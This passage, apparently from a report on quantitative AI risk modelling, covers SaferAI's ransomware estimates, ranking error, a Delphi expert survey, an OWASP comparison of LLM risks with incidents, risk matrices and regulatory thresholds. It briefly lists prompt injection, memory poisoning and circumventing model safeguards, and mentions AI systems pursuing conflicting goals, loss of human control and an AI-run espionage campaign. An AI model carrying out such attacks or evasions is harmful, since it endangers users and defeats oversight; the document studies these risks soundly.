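To analyse the uncertainty in the total, SaferAI measured how much knowing any one of the four main factors would narrow the distribution of losses in each of its nine scenarios. It found that all four matter to a similar degree, so better data on one would leave most of the uncertainty in place. This analysis doesn't test whether the order of the bottlenecks or the Shapley shares would change with different inputs. SaferAI could test that with its existing data by calculating both separately for each of the nine experts and reporting how often each step comes first.

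None of the four main factors was consistently the largest cause of the increase across the nine scenarios, and the number of attempts per group was never the largest. Eight of the scenarios use experts simulated by a language model, so the finding about attempts could come from the model's low estimates of quantities.

### Fixed defences and unlimited access

The model assumes that defences stay the same while attackers' AI improves. SaferAI justifies this as a first approximation because attackers are likely to adopt AI faster than defenders, especially when the defenders are small organisations. The assumption probably makes the estimates too high over longer periods. It could also make the ranking of bottlenecks out of date, because if defenders respond most strongly at the step where AI helps attackers most, that step could become harder again.

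SaferAI also assumes that every attacker can use the AI system without restrictions, either by getting around a developer's safeguards or by modifying a freely available model. If AI tripled the expected loss but attackers had access to it in only half of their attempts, the average loss would double. SaferAI left limited access out of the risk model because determined attackers could still get around the safeguards of leading systems at the time. It expects access limits to matter more as safeguards improve.

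### When both benchmarks are saturated

The late-2025 setting is now a historical reference point because developers have since released much more capable systems. As systems approach the top of both benchmarks, the mapping would give a system that only just solves the hardest tasks the same damage estimate as one that can do far more. The benchmarks would also no longer meet SaferAI's condition that an indicator should have room for improvement.

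Replacing the saturated benchmarks would require adding harder tasks and having experts estimate every factor again at the new levels. SaferAI says it is working on other indicators, including simulated computer networks, records of how AI systems work through a task, and incident reports. Saturation does help researchers check the experts' estimates for saturated benchmarks, which were forecasts about hypothetical systems. Once such systems exist, researchers can start to compare those forecasts with actual losses.

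In 2026, SaferAI said that it had not yet validated its models against incident data. Murray and colleagues explain how numerical forecasts make such validation possible. If a model predicts a tenfold rise in damage and yearly records show no change, the modellers know that they must look for a mistake. The comparison would have to account for better defences and restricted access. Otherwise, the whole model could look wrong when only its assumptions about those two factors were wrong.

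The baseline can be roughly checked against reported attacks. According to SaferAI's sources, there are 600 to 800 claimed ransomware attacks a month worldwide. Applying the same shares for business size, type of extortion and method of entry leaves about 330 to 450 a year by attackers of every skill level. The 220 technical successes calculated above would be about half to two-thirds of these. That is high for groups that make up less than a third of affiliates, but it is the right order of magnitude. The check does not test the estimate of AI's effect, which is the part that depends on the panel.

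*Assessing the Risk of AI-Enabled Computer Worms*, published by the Centre for the Governance of AI, reports another group of respondents' estimates of what would happen if AI enabled a quarter of moderately skilled attackers to develop elite exploits. If this capability were widely available, the median estimate of total expected damage would rise two- to fivefold, to tens of billions of dollars a year. The median probability of at least one worm attack costing $10 billion or more in 2026 would roughly triple. These figures can't confirm SaferAI's, because they concern another kind of attack and also come from expert judgement.

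SaferAI plans to publish all nine models in full and has begun to apply the method to chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks. Its researchers are taking a more qualitative approach to the loss of human control over AI.

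## Ranking hazards with yes-or-no outcomes

SaferAI's ransomware model estimates the loss from a single hazard. Governments and AI companies have to choose between many hazards, and for that they mainly need to rank them correctly. Errors that would make an estimate of the total loss useless can leave the ranking unchanged. But a modeller who ignores how large each harm would be can get the ranking wrong even if every probability is right.

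### How often noise reverses two hazards

Suppose hazard A truly has a larger expected loss than hazard B, and let d be the difference between the logarithms of the two losses. The estimate for each hazard has an error on the log scale with standard deviation s, and the two errors have a correlation of r. The estimated difference is then d plus the difference between the errors, which has a variance of

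s² + s² − 2rs² = 2s²(1 − r)

If the errors follow a normal distribution, the estimates put the hazards in the right order with probability

Φ(d ÷ (s × √(2(1 − r))))

where Φ is the normal distribution function, the share of a bell curve that lies below a given value. An s of 1.70 is the error of a six-step chain whose steps are each typically off by a factor of 2. For a tenfold gap, d is ln 10, or 2.30. With uncorrelated errors, the value in the brackets is 2.30 ÷ (1.70 × 1.41) = 0.96, which gives 83%. Other gaps give these chances of a correct order:

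| True gap between the hazards | Uncorrelated errors (r = 0) | Correlated errors (r = 0.8) |
|---|---|---|
| Twofold | 61% | 74% |
| Threefold | 68% | 85% |
| Tenfold | 83% | 98% |
| A hundredfold | 97% | over 99.9% |

A ranking is more accurate when the errors for different hazards are correlated, even though correlation between the errors at different steps makes a chain's total less accurate. The errors for two hazards tend to be correlated when the same experts assess both, or when both involve the same step, such as getting into a company's network. A modeller who wants a ranking should therefore have one panel assess every hazard.

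A bias that multiplies every estimate by the same factor does not affect the ranking, because it cancels when hazards are compared. But a bias towards one hazard can change the ranking. Suppose A is three times as large as B, but experts overestimate B fivefold because it is more vivid. The chance of ranking them correctly falls from 68% to 42% if the errors are uncorrelated, and from 85% to 32% if their correlation is 0.8. The fall is larger with correlated errors because they add less noise to the comparison, so the bias determines the ranking more often.

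Picking the worst hazard from a long list is harder than comparing two. If the worst hazard is ten times as large as each of nine others, it ranks first about 46% of the time when errors are uncorrelated and 91% of the time when their correlation is 0.8.

### Probability without severity

A model with yes-or-no outcomes ranks hazards by how likely they are. In this example, that order is wrong even though the probabilities are exact:

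| Hazard | Probability | Loss if it happens | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 12% | $100 billion | $12 billion |
| B | 6% | $1 trillion | $60 billion |

A is twice as likely as B, but B is ten times as severe, so A has a fifth of B's expected loss. When the less likely hazard is more severe, ranking by probability gives the right order only if the hazards differ by a larger factor in probability than in severity.

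Two states are enough if all the hazards would do about the same damage on average when they happen. They are also enough if the decision depends only on whether a harm passes a single threshold, as it might for human extinction, or if the variable is a step that attackers either complete or don't. The medical networks lost no significant accuracy with two states instead of four, but they were used to identify diseases, not to estimate how much harm a disease would do.

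Adding severity can make the ranking less accurate, because experts may estimate severity badly. Suppose one hazard is three times as likely as another, the probability estimates have an s of 1.70, severity estimates are typically off by a factor of 10, and all the errors are independent. If the hazards are equally severe, adding the severity estimates lowers the chance of a correct order from 68% to 61%. If the less likely hazard is ten times as severe, adding them raises the chance from 32% to 62%. A modeller who doesn't know whether severities differ therefore has more to gain than to lose by including even poor severity estimates.

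The probability tables can stay manageable if only the outcome has more than two levels. A four-level outcome with three yes-or-no causes needs 24 probabilities, compared with 192 if the causes also have four levels.

### A panel with five levels of harm

Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026), in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, asked 272 experts from 37 countries to assess 24 AI risks using five levels of severity. Their Delphi study had three rounds between September and November 2025, and 214 of the experts completed all three.

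For each risk, an expert divided 100 percentage points among the five levels, according to how much harm the risk would cause by September 2030. The levels covered ten areas of harm, including damage to infrastructure, privacy and democracy. For deaths and money, they were:

| Level | Deaths | Financial loss |
|---|---|---|
| Negligible | None | Under $10,000 |
| Minor | None | $10,000 to $1 million |
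| Substantial | 1 to 99 | $1 million to $100 million |
| Severe | Up to 1 million | $100 million to $10 billion |
| Catastrophic | More than 1 million | $100 billion to more than $10 trillion |

The financial scale has a gap, so a loss of $50 billion belongs to no level. The catastrophic level originally started at $10 billion, but some risks already cause more damage than that every year, so the researchers raised the threshold to $100 billion after a pilot test. They left the severe level unchanged because a sixth level would have made the task harder. An expert who assigns a 10% chance to losses above $100 billion and an 8% chance to losses in the gap could report the chance of catastrophe as either 10% or 18%. That difference is enough to change the ranking of many of the risks.

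The top level has the same problem as yes-or-no outcomes. A loss of $100 billion and one of $10 trillion both count as catastrophic, as do a million deaths and human extinction. Axios' *These 5 AI risks have the highest potential for catastrophe* (2026) summed up the highest results as a 20% chance of AI acquiring dangerous abilities with weapons, or of harm that "could kill millions". But an expert could have given 20% while thinking only of financial losses, or of a collapse of democracy with no deaths. Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that the levels may not match across areas. They suggest that permanent authoritarian rule, which they place in the catastrophic level, may be closer in severity to 100 million deaths than to 1 million.

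The experts estimated the chance of catastrophe from each of the 24 risks under two scenarios. In "business as usual", governments and organisations take no further measures against AI risks, while in "pragmatic mitigations" they make cost-effective efforts to reduce them. Under business as usual, the experts gave 18 risks at least a 10% chance of catastrophe. With mitigation, five risks stayed above 10% and all 24 stayed above 5%.

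In the press release on GlobeNewswire (2026), the researchers caution against combining these probabilities into one figure, because the categories overlap and the risks may interact. Treating 18 risks of 10% as independent would give an 85% chance of at least one catastrophe. If the same few events caused all of them, the true figure could be close to 10%.

### Three orders from the same experts

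The study supports three different rankings. One uses the average probability of catastrophe. Another uses mean severity, which treats the levels as the numbers 1 to 5 and averages them. For the last one, the experts chose up to three risks that concerned them most. These are the results for the five risks with the highest mean severity:

| Risk | Chance of catastrophe (95% interval) | The same with mitigation | Mean severity | Share of experts choosing it as a top concern |
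|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous capabilities | 21.5% (16.9% to 26.4%) | 12% | 3.49 | 21.6% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 21.0% (15.1% to 27.5%) | 12% | 3.49 | 26.8% |
| Power centralization | 18.0% (12.1% to 24.8%) | 11% | 3.47 | 23.5% |
| Competitive dynamics | 16.6% (12.0% to 21.6%) | 7% | 3.49 | Outside the top five |
| False information | 12.8% (8.9% to 18.1%) | 5% to 10% | 3.44 | Outside the top five |

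"Dangerous capabilities" covers AI systems that can cause mass harm through misuse, an accident or their own aims. "Competitive dynamics" is the pressure a race puts on companies and states to release unsafe systems.

False information is fifth by mean severity but no higher than seventh by chance of catastrophe. AI systems pursuing goals that conflict with human ones, at about 17%, and failures of governance, at about 14%, are both above it. The orders differ because mean severity treats each step up the scale as equally large, while the losses grow about a hundredfold. Suppose one risk has an even chance of being substantial or severe, and another has a 25% chance of each level from minor to catastrophic. Both have a mean severity of 3.5. Using the geometric midpoint of each financial range and $100 billion for a catastrophe, the expected losses are:

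0.5 × $10 million + 0.5 × $1 billion ≈ $0.5 billion

0.25 × ($0.1 million + $10 million + $1 billion + $100 billion) ≈ $25 billion

Two risks with the same mean severity can therefore differ fiftyfold in expected loss. Of the three rankings, the ranking by chance of catastrophe is the best guide to expected loss, although it leaves out how bad each catastrophe would be.

The ranking by concern differs even more. Overreliance on AI systems ranked eighth by concern and 20th by mean severity. Everyone on the panel answered the question about concern, but experts rated severity only for risks they said they knew about. Saeri and colleagues suggest that experts may have found risks outside their field more striking, or may have cared about something the severity scale left out.

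Most of the averages in the table are too close to rank the risks reliably. Dangerous capabilities and weapons differ by half a percentage point, but each average has an error of two to three points. The clearest difference, 8.7 points, is between dangerous capabilities and false information. If the errors are independent, the two intervals imply a 95% range of roughly 2 to 15 points for this difference. Even this evidence is weaker than it looks, because the five risks form ten pairs. If all five were really equal, the chance that at least one pair would show a gap this clear could be as high as 10%. The shares for top concerns are also close. Weapons and dangerous capabilities differ by about five points, which is only about 1.4 times the standard error of the difference.

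Many experts rated several of the risks, so comparing each expert's own ratings would be a more precise test. Anyone could use the data Saeri and colleagues published to calculate how often each risk comes first. Based on the published averages, it is safest to treat the first four risks as one group, with false information probably less likely to cause a catastrophe.

The intervals also measure only how much the averages might change with a different sample of similar experts. They don't account for bias, which in this study may differ from one risk to another. Between 34 and 163 people rated each risk, and Saeri and colleagues note that experts may be especially worried about their own fields. If weapons specialists are more alarmist about weapons than misinformation specialists are about misinformation, the bias doesn't cancel out when the two risks are compared. Having everyone rate at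 least a few common risks would let the researchers measure this bias.

Mitigation also changes the ranking. The estimated chance of catastrophe from competitive dynamics fell by 58%, from 16.6% to 7%, while the chances for the three risks above it in the table fell by 39% to 44%. Environmental harm, which is outside the top five for mean severity, had one of the three highest chances of catastrophe with mitigation, at 12%. Comparing percentage falls partly corrects for larger risks having more room to shrink. But the scenario didn't specify any measures, so experts may have imagined different ones for different risks. The results can't show which measures would work or what they would cost.

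### Comparing two panels

The highest figure in the Delphi study, 21.5%, is about 70 times the 0.3% that the median expert on the Forecasting Research Institute's panel gave for an AI catastrophe by 2030. The two panels were answering very different questions:

| | Delphi study | Forecasting Research Institute panel |
|---|---|---|
| Deaths required | More than 1 million | More than 10% of the world's population within five years, or about 820 million |
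| Other harms that qualify | A $100 billion loss, or comparable harm to rights, democracy or privacy | None |
| How the answers were pooled | Mean | Median |

The difference in deaths alone would account for the gap if every tenfold increase in the number of deaths made an event just over four times less likely. The other harms would raise the Delphi figure further, and so would using a mean, which a few very worried experts can pull far above the median. Anyone could remove this last difference by calculating medians for the Delphi study from the published data.

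Experts' risk estimates also depend on the pace of AI progress they assume. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* reports that the median expert's probability for 2030 was 0.08% if AI progress is slow and 1% if it is rapid. In the Delphi study, "business as usual" describes what governments and organisations do about the risks but doesn't specify the pace of AI progress, so some experts may have imagined much more capable systems than others.

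The institute's panel also estimated the chance of a less severe AI-driven event, one that kills at least 50 people or causes $100 billion in damage. The median expert gave this a 62% chance by 2050 and, if it happens, a 25% chance of happening by 2031. Multiplying the two gives about 16% by 2031, close to the Delphi results. But the Delphi threshold was a million deaths, and for an event that severe the institute's panel would probably have given a lower figure than the Delphi experts did. Saeri and colleagues recognise that their experts might overestimate, since specialists often give extreme outcomes much higher probabilities than superforecasters do.

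Definitions that combine deaths with money can also change a ranking. If the death and dollar thresholds for the Delphi study's catastrophic level are equally bad, one death counts the same as $100,000. The automated forecasts published by the Forecasting Research Institute use thresholds such as 100,000 deaths or $220 billion in damage, which puts one death at $2.2 million. Suppose one hazard kills 200,000 people and another costs $150 billion. The Delphi scale rates the first as severe and the second as catastrophic, but at $2.2 million per death the first is almost three times as bad. Neither organisation presents its thresholds as the value of a life, but anyone who ranks hazards by them is implicitly putting a price on one.

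A modeller who needs to estimate severity would learn more by asking experts about several thresholds in a single unit, such as the chance of more than 1,000, 1 million and 100 million deaths. Experts could give separate answers for financial losses, and the people using the ranking could decide how to weigh deaths against money.

### A ranking checked against incidents

Security flaws in AI products produce thousands of reports, so a ranking of them can be checked, unlike a ranking of hazards that have never happened. OWASP, a non-profit organisation for software security, publishes a list of the ten most important risks for applications that use large language models. Lambros and Wilson (2026), in *Incident-Data Robustness Analysis of the OWASP Top 10 for LLM Applications (2026)*, compared the expert vote behind the 2026 list with public records of incidents. Lambros and Wilson help lead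 the OWASP project, and their analysis has not been peer reviewed.

About 29 practitioners had scored 20 candidate risks for importance. To compare these scores with incident data, the researchers used language models to sort 6,639 incidents into the same 20 categories. Most of the incidents came from databases of software vulnerabilities, and 342 came from a database of harms and controversies involving AI. The researchers then estimated how often each kind of incident occurs, allowing for the models' sorting errors.

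They measured agreement with a weighted version of Cohen's kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for no more agreement than chance would produce. Small differences in rank lower it less than large ones. The result was 0.20, with a 90% interval from −0.16 to 0.57, so the two rankings might agree moderately or not at all. These five risks showed the largest differences:

| Risk | Expert rank (90% interval) | Incident rank (90% interval) |
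|---|---|---|
| Prompt injection (hidden or hostile instructions that an AI system follows) | 1 (1 to 2) | 12 (4 to 18) |
| Persistent memory poisoning (planting false information in what a system remembers) | 4 (2 to 7) | 16 (6 to 20) |
| Attacks on the interfaces that connect AI systems to tools | 7 (5 to 9) | 16 (6 to 20) |
| Misinformation | 13 (9 to 16) | 2 (1 to 5) |
| Use of language models as weapons | 17 (13 to 20) | 8 (3 to 15) |

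The experts scored importance, while the incident ranking measures only frequency, so the differences don't show that the experts were wrong. A harmless bug and a breach affecting millions of people each count as one incident, which gives the comparison the same weakness as a model with yes-or-no outcomes. Weighting each incident by the damage it caused could close some of the gaps.

Incident records also lag behind new threats and reflect existing defences. Attacks on an AI system's memory or its connections to tools are recent, so few have reached public databases. Developers defend against prompt injection, so fewer attacks succeed and get reported. A low count may therefore mean that the defences work, and cutting their budget in response could bring the incidents back.

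The categories are hard to apply. A political deepfake can count as misinformation, use of AI as a weapon, or an attack that uses images or sound to bypass a safety filter. For one category, attacks on the databases that supply a language model with documents, only 13% of the labels were correct. One person checked the 1,200 incidents that served as the answer key and overruled the language models' consensus on 553 of them. About 38% of the 1,200 fit none of the 20 categories, but the classifier used for the incident ranking assigned every incident to one.

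Lambros and Wilson call the expert ranking "robust" because four other language models did not produce a more accurate incident ranking. That test supports the way they counted incidents but provides no evidence about the experts' judgement. Three of the four models had also taken part in the original labelling.

Their way of presenting the final result is more useful. They combined the votes and the incidents, weighted at 75% and 25%, and repeated the calculation 16,000 times with values drawn from the uncertainty in both. Prompt injection ranked in the top three in 99% of the repetitions, and disclosure of sensitive information in 95%. Three risks formed a middle group, followed by a group of five in which the last four were too close to put in order. The 99% for prompt injection depends heavily on the weight given to the votes, since it ranked 12th on incidents alone. But grouping the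 risks stops readers from acting on differences that the data don't support, and the Delphi results could be presented in the same way.

### Cox's case against risk matrices

Many organisations rank hazards with a risk matrix, a grid of likelihood against severity in which each cell has a colour or a score. In *What's Wrong with Risk Matrices?* (2008), the risk analyst Louis Anthony Cox argued that such grids can put hazards in the wrong order even when every hazard is in the correct cell.

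One of his examples uses a grid of four cells, with likelihood and severity each running from 0 to 1. A hazard is rated "low" if both values are below 0.5, "medium" if one is above, and "high" if both are. The example assumes that more severe hazards are less likely, with likelihood equal to 0.75 minus severity. A hazard with a likelihood of 0.4 and a severity of 0.35 is rated "low", and its risk is 0.4 × 0.35 = 0.14. Another with a likelihood of 0.65 and a severity of 0.1 is rated "medium", although its risk is only 0.065. Under this assumption, every "medium" hazard has a lower risk than every "low" one, so choosing at random would be better than following the matrix.

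The condition is common, since small accidents usually happen more often than large ones. Cox also found that a typical matrix can correctly and clearly separate only a small share of randomly chosen pairs of hazards, because very different risks fall in the same cell.

Evan Levine replied in *Improving Risk Matrices* (2012) that logarithmic scales remove some of these problems. Suppose each level is ten times the one below on both sides of the grid, and a hazard's score is the sum of its two levels. The consequences for any two correctly placed hazards are then:

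| Difference in score | What it guarantees about the expected losses |
|---|---|
| 0 | They differ by less than a factor of 100 |
| 1 | The hazard with the higher score could still be up to 10 times smaller |
| 2 or more | The hazard with the higher score is larger |

Reversals at a difference of one are also fairly rare, affecting 1 pair in 24 if hazards are spread evenly within their cells on the logarithmic scale. In the scheme by Wisakanto and colleagues, however, one severity level spans a factor of more than 140, so a difference of two would not guarantee the right order.

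Another defence of the matrix is that it adds little to the errors already in the estimates. With an s of 1.70 and uncorrelated errors, experts correctly rank two hazards that differ tenfold 83% of the time. If rounding to tenfold levels on both scales acts as further independent noise, this share falls only to about 80%. The loss would be greater for hazards with good data, where the estimates are more accurate than the levels.

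In *Recommendations on the Use and Design of Risk Matrices*, Nijs Jan Duijm (2015) accepted much of the criticism and proposed plotting hazards on a diagram with continuous scales. This keeps the visual format that makes matrices popular but avoids the jumps at the edges of cells. Experts can also draw each hazard as an area instead of a point, so readers can see which hazards overlap.

Cox also objects that even a perfect ranking of risks is a poor guide to spending, and none of these changes resolves that problem. Suppose one programme could cut the $60 billion expected loss from hazard B by 5%, and another with the same budget could cut the $12 billion expected loss from hazard A by half. The first would save $3 billion and the second $6 billion, so the money should go to reducing the smaller risk. To make that choice, a modeller needs estimates of how much each programme would reduce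 the loss, which neither a matrix nor the Delphi study provides.

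## Using the estimates for thresholds and other decisions

A safeguard is worth buying if it costs less than the expected loss it prevents. Suppose a safeguard costs $1 billion and would certainly prevent a loss of $100 billion. It is worth buying if the probability of the loss is above $1 billion ÷ $100 billion, or 1%. A decision-maker therefore only has to know whether the probability is above or below 1%.

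### When an error changes the decision

An estimate can be badly wrong without affecting this choice. If the true risk is 20% and experts put it at 2%, they are wrong by a factor of ten but still recommend the safeguard. A much smaller error can lead to the wrong choice, as when the true risk is 1.2% and they put it at 0.8%. But that mistake costs only $0.2 billion in expectation, which is the expected loss of $1.2 billion minus the $1 billion saved by skipping the safeguard.

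The table shows how often mistakes would happen if estimates were typically off by a factor of 5.5, like the total for the six-step attack with independent errors:

| True risk | Error that leads to the wrong choice | Chance of such an error | Cost of the wrong choice | Chance × cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05% | More than 20 times too high | 4% | $0.95 billion | $0.04 billion |
| 0.5% | More than 2 times too high | 34% | $0.5 billion | $0.17 billion |
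| 2% | More than 2 times too low | 34% | $1 billion | $0.34 billion |
| 20% | More than 20 times too low | 4% | $19 billion | $0.74 billion |

Wrongly omitting the safeguard requires a far larger underestimate when the true risk is 20% than when it is 2%. An error that large is less likely, but omitting the safeguard at 20% does so much more damage that the expected harm is still greater. If estimates were typically off by only a factor of 2, the chance of a twentyfold underestimate would be less than 1 in 100,000, and mistakes at true risks near 1% would matter most. Reducing very large errors is therefore more valuable than refining estimates that are already roughly right.

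An unnecessary safeguard wastes at most $1 billion, while a missing one can cost up to $99 billion. The decision-maker should therefore use the average of the plausible risks instead of the best guess. If the best guess is 0.5% and the true risk is typically higher or lower by a factor of 5.5, the average is about 2%, because the high values raise it more than the low values reduce it. The safeguard is then worth buying, even though the best guess is below the break-even risk of 1%.

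### When a better estimate is worth buying

The value of information is the expected gain from learning something before making a decision. Suppose a decision-maker sees an 80% chance that the risk is 0.2% and a 20% chance that it is 3%. The average is 0.76%, so the safeguard isn't worth buying yet. A study that reveals the true figure would change that choice in one case out of five, which makes it worth

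0.2 × ($3 billion − $1 billion) = $400 million.

A study that identifies the right figure only 80% of the time would be worth less than a perfect one. It would indicate a 3% risk in 32% of cases, and half of those results would be wrong. The average risk after such a result would be 1.6%, so buying the safeguard would gain $0.6 billion. With a 32% chance of that gain, the study would be worth about $190 million.

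If the experts instead disagree over whether the risk is 2% or 20%, the same study has no value for this decision, because the safeguard is worth adopting at either level.

Evidence is worth less if it takes time to collect. If the 3% risk is spread evenly over ten years and the perfect study takes one year, a tenth of the risk falls before anyone can act on the results, and the study's value drops from $400 million to $340 million. That is still far more than the $10,000 that SaferAI's ransomware elicitation cost, but a panel is worth paying for only if its answers could change what someone does.

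### Why a threshold is harder than a ranking

A risk threshold replaces the comparison of costs and benefits with a fixed limit. If a bias makes every estimate a third of the true value, the order of the hazards does not change, but a hazard with up to three times the permitted risk will look acceptable.

Regulators can guard against random error with a safety margin. If they know nothing else about the risk, they can be about 95% sure that it is below the limit when the estimate is below

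limit ÷ e^(1.645 × s)

Here s is the standard deviation of the error on the logarithmic scale, and 5% of a bell curve lies more than 1.645 standard deviations above its mean. The estimate must therefore be no more than about a third of the limit if estimates are typically off by a factor of 2, and no more than about a sixteenth if they are typically off by a factor of 5.5.

Such a wide margin would block many acceptable systems. A system whose true risk is a fifth of the limit would pass only about 24% of the time. If the regulator calculated s from the experts' disagreements, the margin also would not protect against a bias that the experts share.

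Missing scenarios cause a further error, which always makes the estimate of total risk too low. In the workshop report, Jackson and colleagues point out that modellers can cover only part of the huge range of possible AI harms, so many models may give only a lower bound on the total risk. Nobody has an objective test for whether a set of scenarios is complete enough. The problem is worst for the loss of human control over AI, because there are no past cases to help modellers identify what is missing.

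Suppose the modelled scenarios add up to an expected loss of $3 million a year and the limit is $5 million. The true total is within the limit only if those scenarios cover at least 60% of the risk. If they cover a third of it, the total is $9 million. If the modelled scenarios alone came to $6 million, the total would be too high regardless of what was missing. A partial model can therefore show that a system is too dangerous, provided that the experts haven't overestimated the scenarios it contains, but it can't show that the system is safe enough.

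### What laws and company frameworks require

Providers of the most advanced general-purpose AI models can use the *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025) to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. The code's first commitment, reproduced in *AI Act Documents*, requires them to adopt a framework that keeps systemic risks "acceptable". CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, explains that they must also model how harmful scenarios could unfold and assess the probability and severity of every systemic risk they identify.

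The code lets a company express its estimate as a number, a band or a word such as "moderate". The company also defines its own risk tiers, mainly by what a model can do. The code often calls for methods that are at least "state of the art", but as the workshop report notes, it doesn't define the term and researchers don't agree on which methods qualify.

*California SB 53* (2025) requires large AI developers to publish a safety framework. According to the California Assembly, the law covers any "foreseeable and material risk" that a frontier model will materially contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people or to more than $1 billion in damage. The law gives numbers for severity but not for probability, so a "material" risk could be 1 in 100 or 1 in 100,000. For a $1 billion loss, the expected loss would be $10 million in the first case and $10,000 in the second.

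The California law requires developers to describe the thresholds they use to judge whether a model's capabilities could pose a catastrophic risk, but they can do this without stating any probability. Jackson and colleagues overstate the requirement in their paper on cyber thresholds when they say developers must specify measurable thresholds.

The same paper reviews the frameworks that AI companies had published by January 2026. It found that their cyber thresholds generally lacked probabilities too, although some contained other numbers:

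| Company | Number in the framework |
|---|---|
| Magic | A model makes it at least 10 times cheaper for expert attackers to find new software flaws or break critical infrastructure |
| Meta | A model finds and exploits flaws that would take expert teams a month or more to find |
| xAI | Malicious use causes more than 100 deaths or $1 billion in damage |

OpenAI once proposed treating a model as high-risk if it more than doubled people's productivity on important cyber tasks, but later removed that figure. Its current categories describe capabilities. In September 2026, OpenAI placed GPT-6 Astra in its critical category for cybersecurity based on what the system could do, not on how often attacks would succeed or what they would cost.

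Companies revise these documents often, and in February 2026 Anthropic replaced the version covered in the review. But neither the two legal texts nor the frameworks in the review require a company to show that the probability of a harm is below a stated figure. A company can therefore use a coarse judgement to comply, and outsiders can't easily tell whether two companies mean the same thing by "acceptable" or "material".

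### A Bayesian network for the threshold

Jackson and colleagues propose using a Bayesian network to calculate the probability that a system has crossed a threshold. The network's final variable would have states such as low, medium, high and intolerable. They would estimate the probabilities for the other variables from benchmarks, simulated attacks, incident data and expert judgement, and update the result as new evidence arrived. A high enough probability of "intolerable" could trigger closer monitoring or limits on release. Developers could also ask which capability, if it improved unexpectedly, would bring the system closest to the threshold.

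The researchers illustrate the idea with phishing, in which attackers send deceptive messages to steal information or get into a network. In one experiment they cite, 54% of people clicked a link in targeted messages from a fully automated AI system, compared with 12% for ordinary phishing. Human experts did about as well as the AI.

A measured figure like this covers only one step. In an invented example, email filters let through 10% of ordinary phishing messages and, by experts' estimates, between 5% and 40% of the AI system's messages. The chance that a message leads to a click then rises from 1.2% to between 2.7% and 21.6%. This eightfold range comes from the experts' uncertainty about the filters, since the click rate was measured in an experiment.

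The proposal is still a plan, and the researchers have built only small illustrative networks. They acknowledge that no standard method exists for turning test results into probabilities. Their phishing diagram ends when an employee opens a malicious email, well before any loss occurs. They suggest checking whether a finished network, given earlier data, would have predicted later incidents, such as a 2025 espionage campaign in which an AI system carried out 80% to 90% of the tactical work. Nobody has yet shown that a network can pass such a test, or that two teams would get similar results from the same evidence.

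Some problems would remain even with good data. The workshop report notes that a standard Bayesian network can't contain loops, so it can't directly represent attackers and defenders reacting to each other. The network also can't determine how much risk is tolerable. If it gives a 15% probability of "intolerable", someone still has to decide whether 15% justifies delaying a product. Jackson and colleagues consider this a question for society, and a difficult one because the people at risk from cyberattacks have little control over AI companies.

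### The reactor study of 1975

American nuclear regulators have had to decide how far to trust a total risk estimate that rests partly on judgement. The Reactor Safety Study (WASH-1400), led by Norman Rasmussen of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, estimated that a reactor's core would melt about once in 20,000 years of operation. Its analysts had failure records for parts such as pumps and valves, but they relied much more on judgement for human errors and for failures with a common cause.

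For example, suppose that two pumps each fail with a probability of 1 in 100. Both fail with a probability of 1 in 10,000 if the failures are independent, and 1 in 100 if one pump never fails without the other. Where the analysts couldn't tell how strong the connection was, they sometimes used the geometric mean of these limits:

√(0.0001 × 0.01) = 0.001, or 1 in 1,000.

This is a reasonable compromise when nothing else is known, but it could be ten times too high or too low.

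In 1978, a review group under the physicist Harold Lewis endorsed the study's basic method and recommended using it more widely. But the group couldn't determine whether the study's accident probabilities were too high or too low, and it concluded that the study had greatly understated its uncertainty. It also criticised the executive summary, which had compared the danger from reactors with that from meteorites. In January 1979, the U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission withdrew its endorsement of the summary and stated that it no longer considered the study's overall risk figure reliable, but it did not reject the method.

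About ten weeks later, a reactor core at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted. A relief valve had stuck open and let cooling water escape, and the operators misread the situation and cut back the emergency cooling. The study had found that small leaks, minor disturbances and human error contributed more to the risk than the large pipe breaks on which regulators had concentrated. Its account of the main sources of risk was therefore useful, even though the regulator had just withdrawn its support for the study's estimate of the total risk.

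The accident provides weaker evidence about the total. American power reactors had by then run for a combined period of about 400 years. If the estimated rate of one core melt per 20,000 reactor-years was right, the chance of at least one melt in that time was about 2%. This suggests that the estimate was too low, but a single partial melt is too little evidence to determine by how much, especially as the study had analysed two plants of other designs. The commission later returned to the method and in 1995 adopted a policy of using it more widely.

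The precedent supports using AI risk models to find weak points before relying on their overall risk estimates. But reactor analysts had advantages that AI modellers lack. They could list most of a plant's parts and the ways each might fail, and they had years of operating records. Jackson and colleagues note that this approach suits AI poorly because general-purpose systems work in open-ended settings and can fail in ways that hide their errors. A reactor changes little from year to year, while developers may replace an AI system within months. The 1975 study also left out sabotage, whereas models of AI misuse deal almost entirely with deliberate attacks.

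### Several models for several questions

Participants in the 2026 workshop largely agreed that the field will need several risk models instead of one. A model for a threshold has to be clear and accurate near the limit, while a model for choosing safeguards has to represent the causes of harm well enough to show what each safeguard would change. Jackson and colleagues warn that using one model for both could distort the results. They add that thresholds fixed in advance probably need simpler, more repeatable models than open-ended research does. The evidence also has to suit the use. For example, the upper bound needed for a threshold must allow for missing scenarios.

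Modellers can also answer one question with an ensemble of models that make different assumptions. Suppose three models put the risk of the $100 billion loss at 0.3%, 0.8% and 4%. Under the first two, the $1 billion safeguard isn't worth buying, but the average is 1.7%, so buying it is the better choice if all three models are equally credible. The spread also gives researchers a reason to find the assumption that makes the third model so different. If only the third model assumes that a single AI system can help many attackers at once, for example, researchers should study that assumption first.

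Weather forecasters can improve on a simple average by using Bayesian model averaging, which gives more weight to models that have predicted past weather well. This has produced narrower and better-calibrated forecasts. Models of AI catastrophe have no comparable record, so modellers would have to choose the weights by judgement. Agreement between models would also be weak evidence if they all drew on the same experts or benchmarks.

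Workshop participants discussed having a body like the IPCC compare independently built models. They also saw risks, because governments have pressed the IPCC towards cautious conclusions and AI companies would have commercial reasons to press the new body the same way.

### The case against using existential risk estimates

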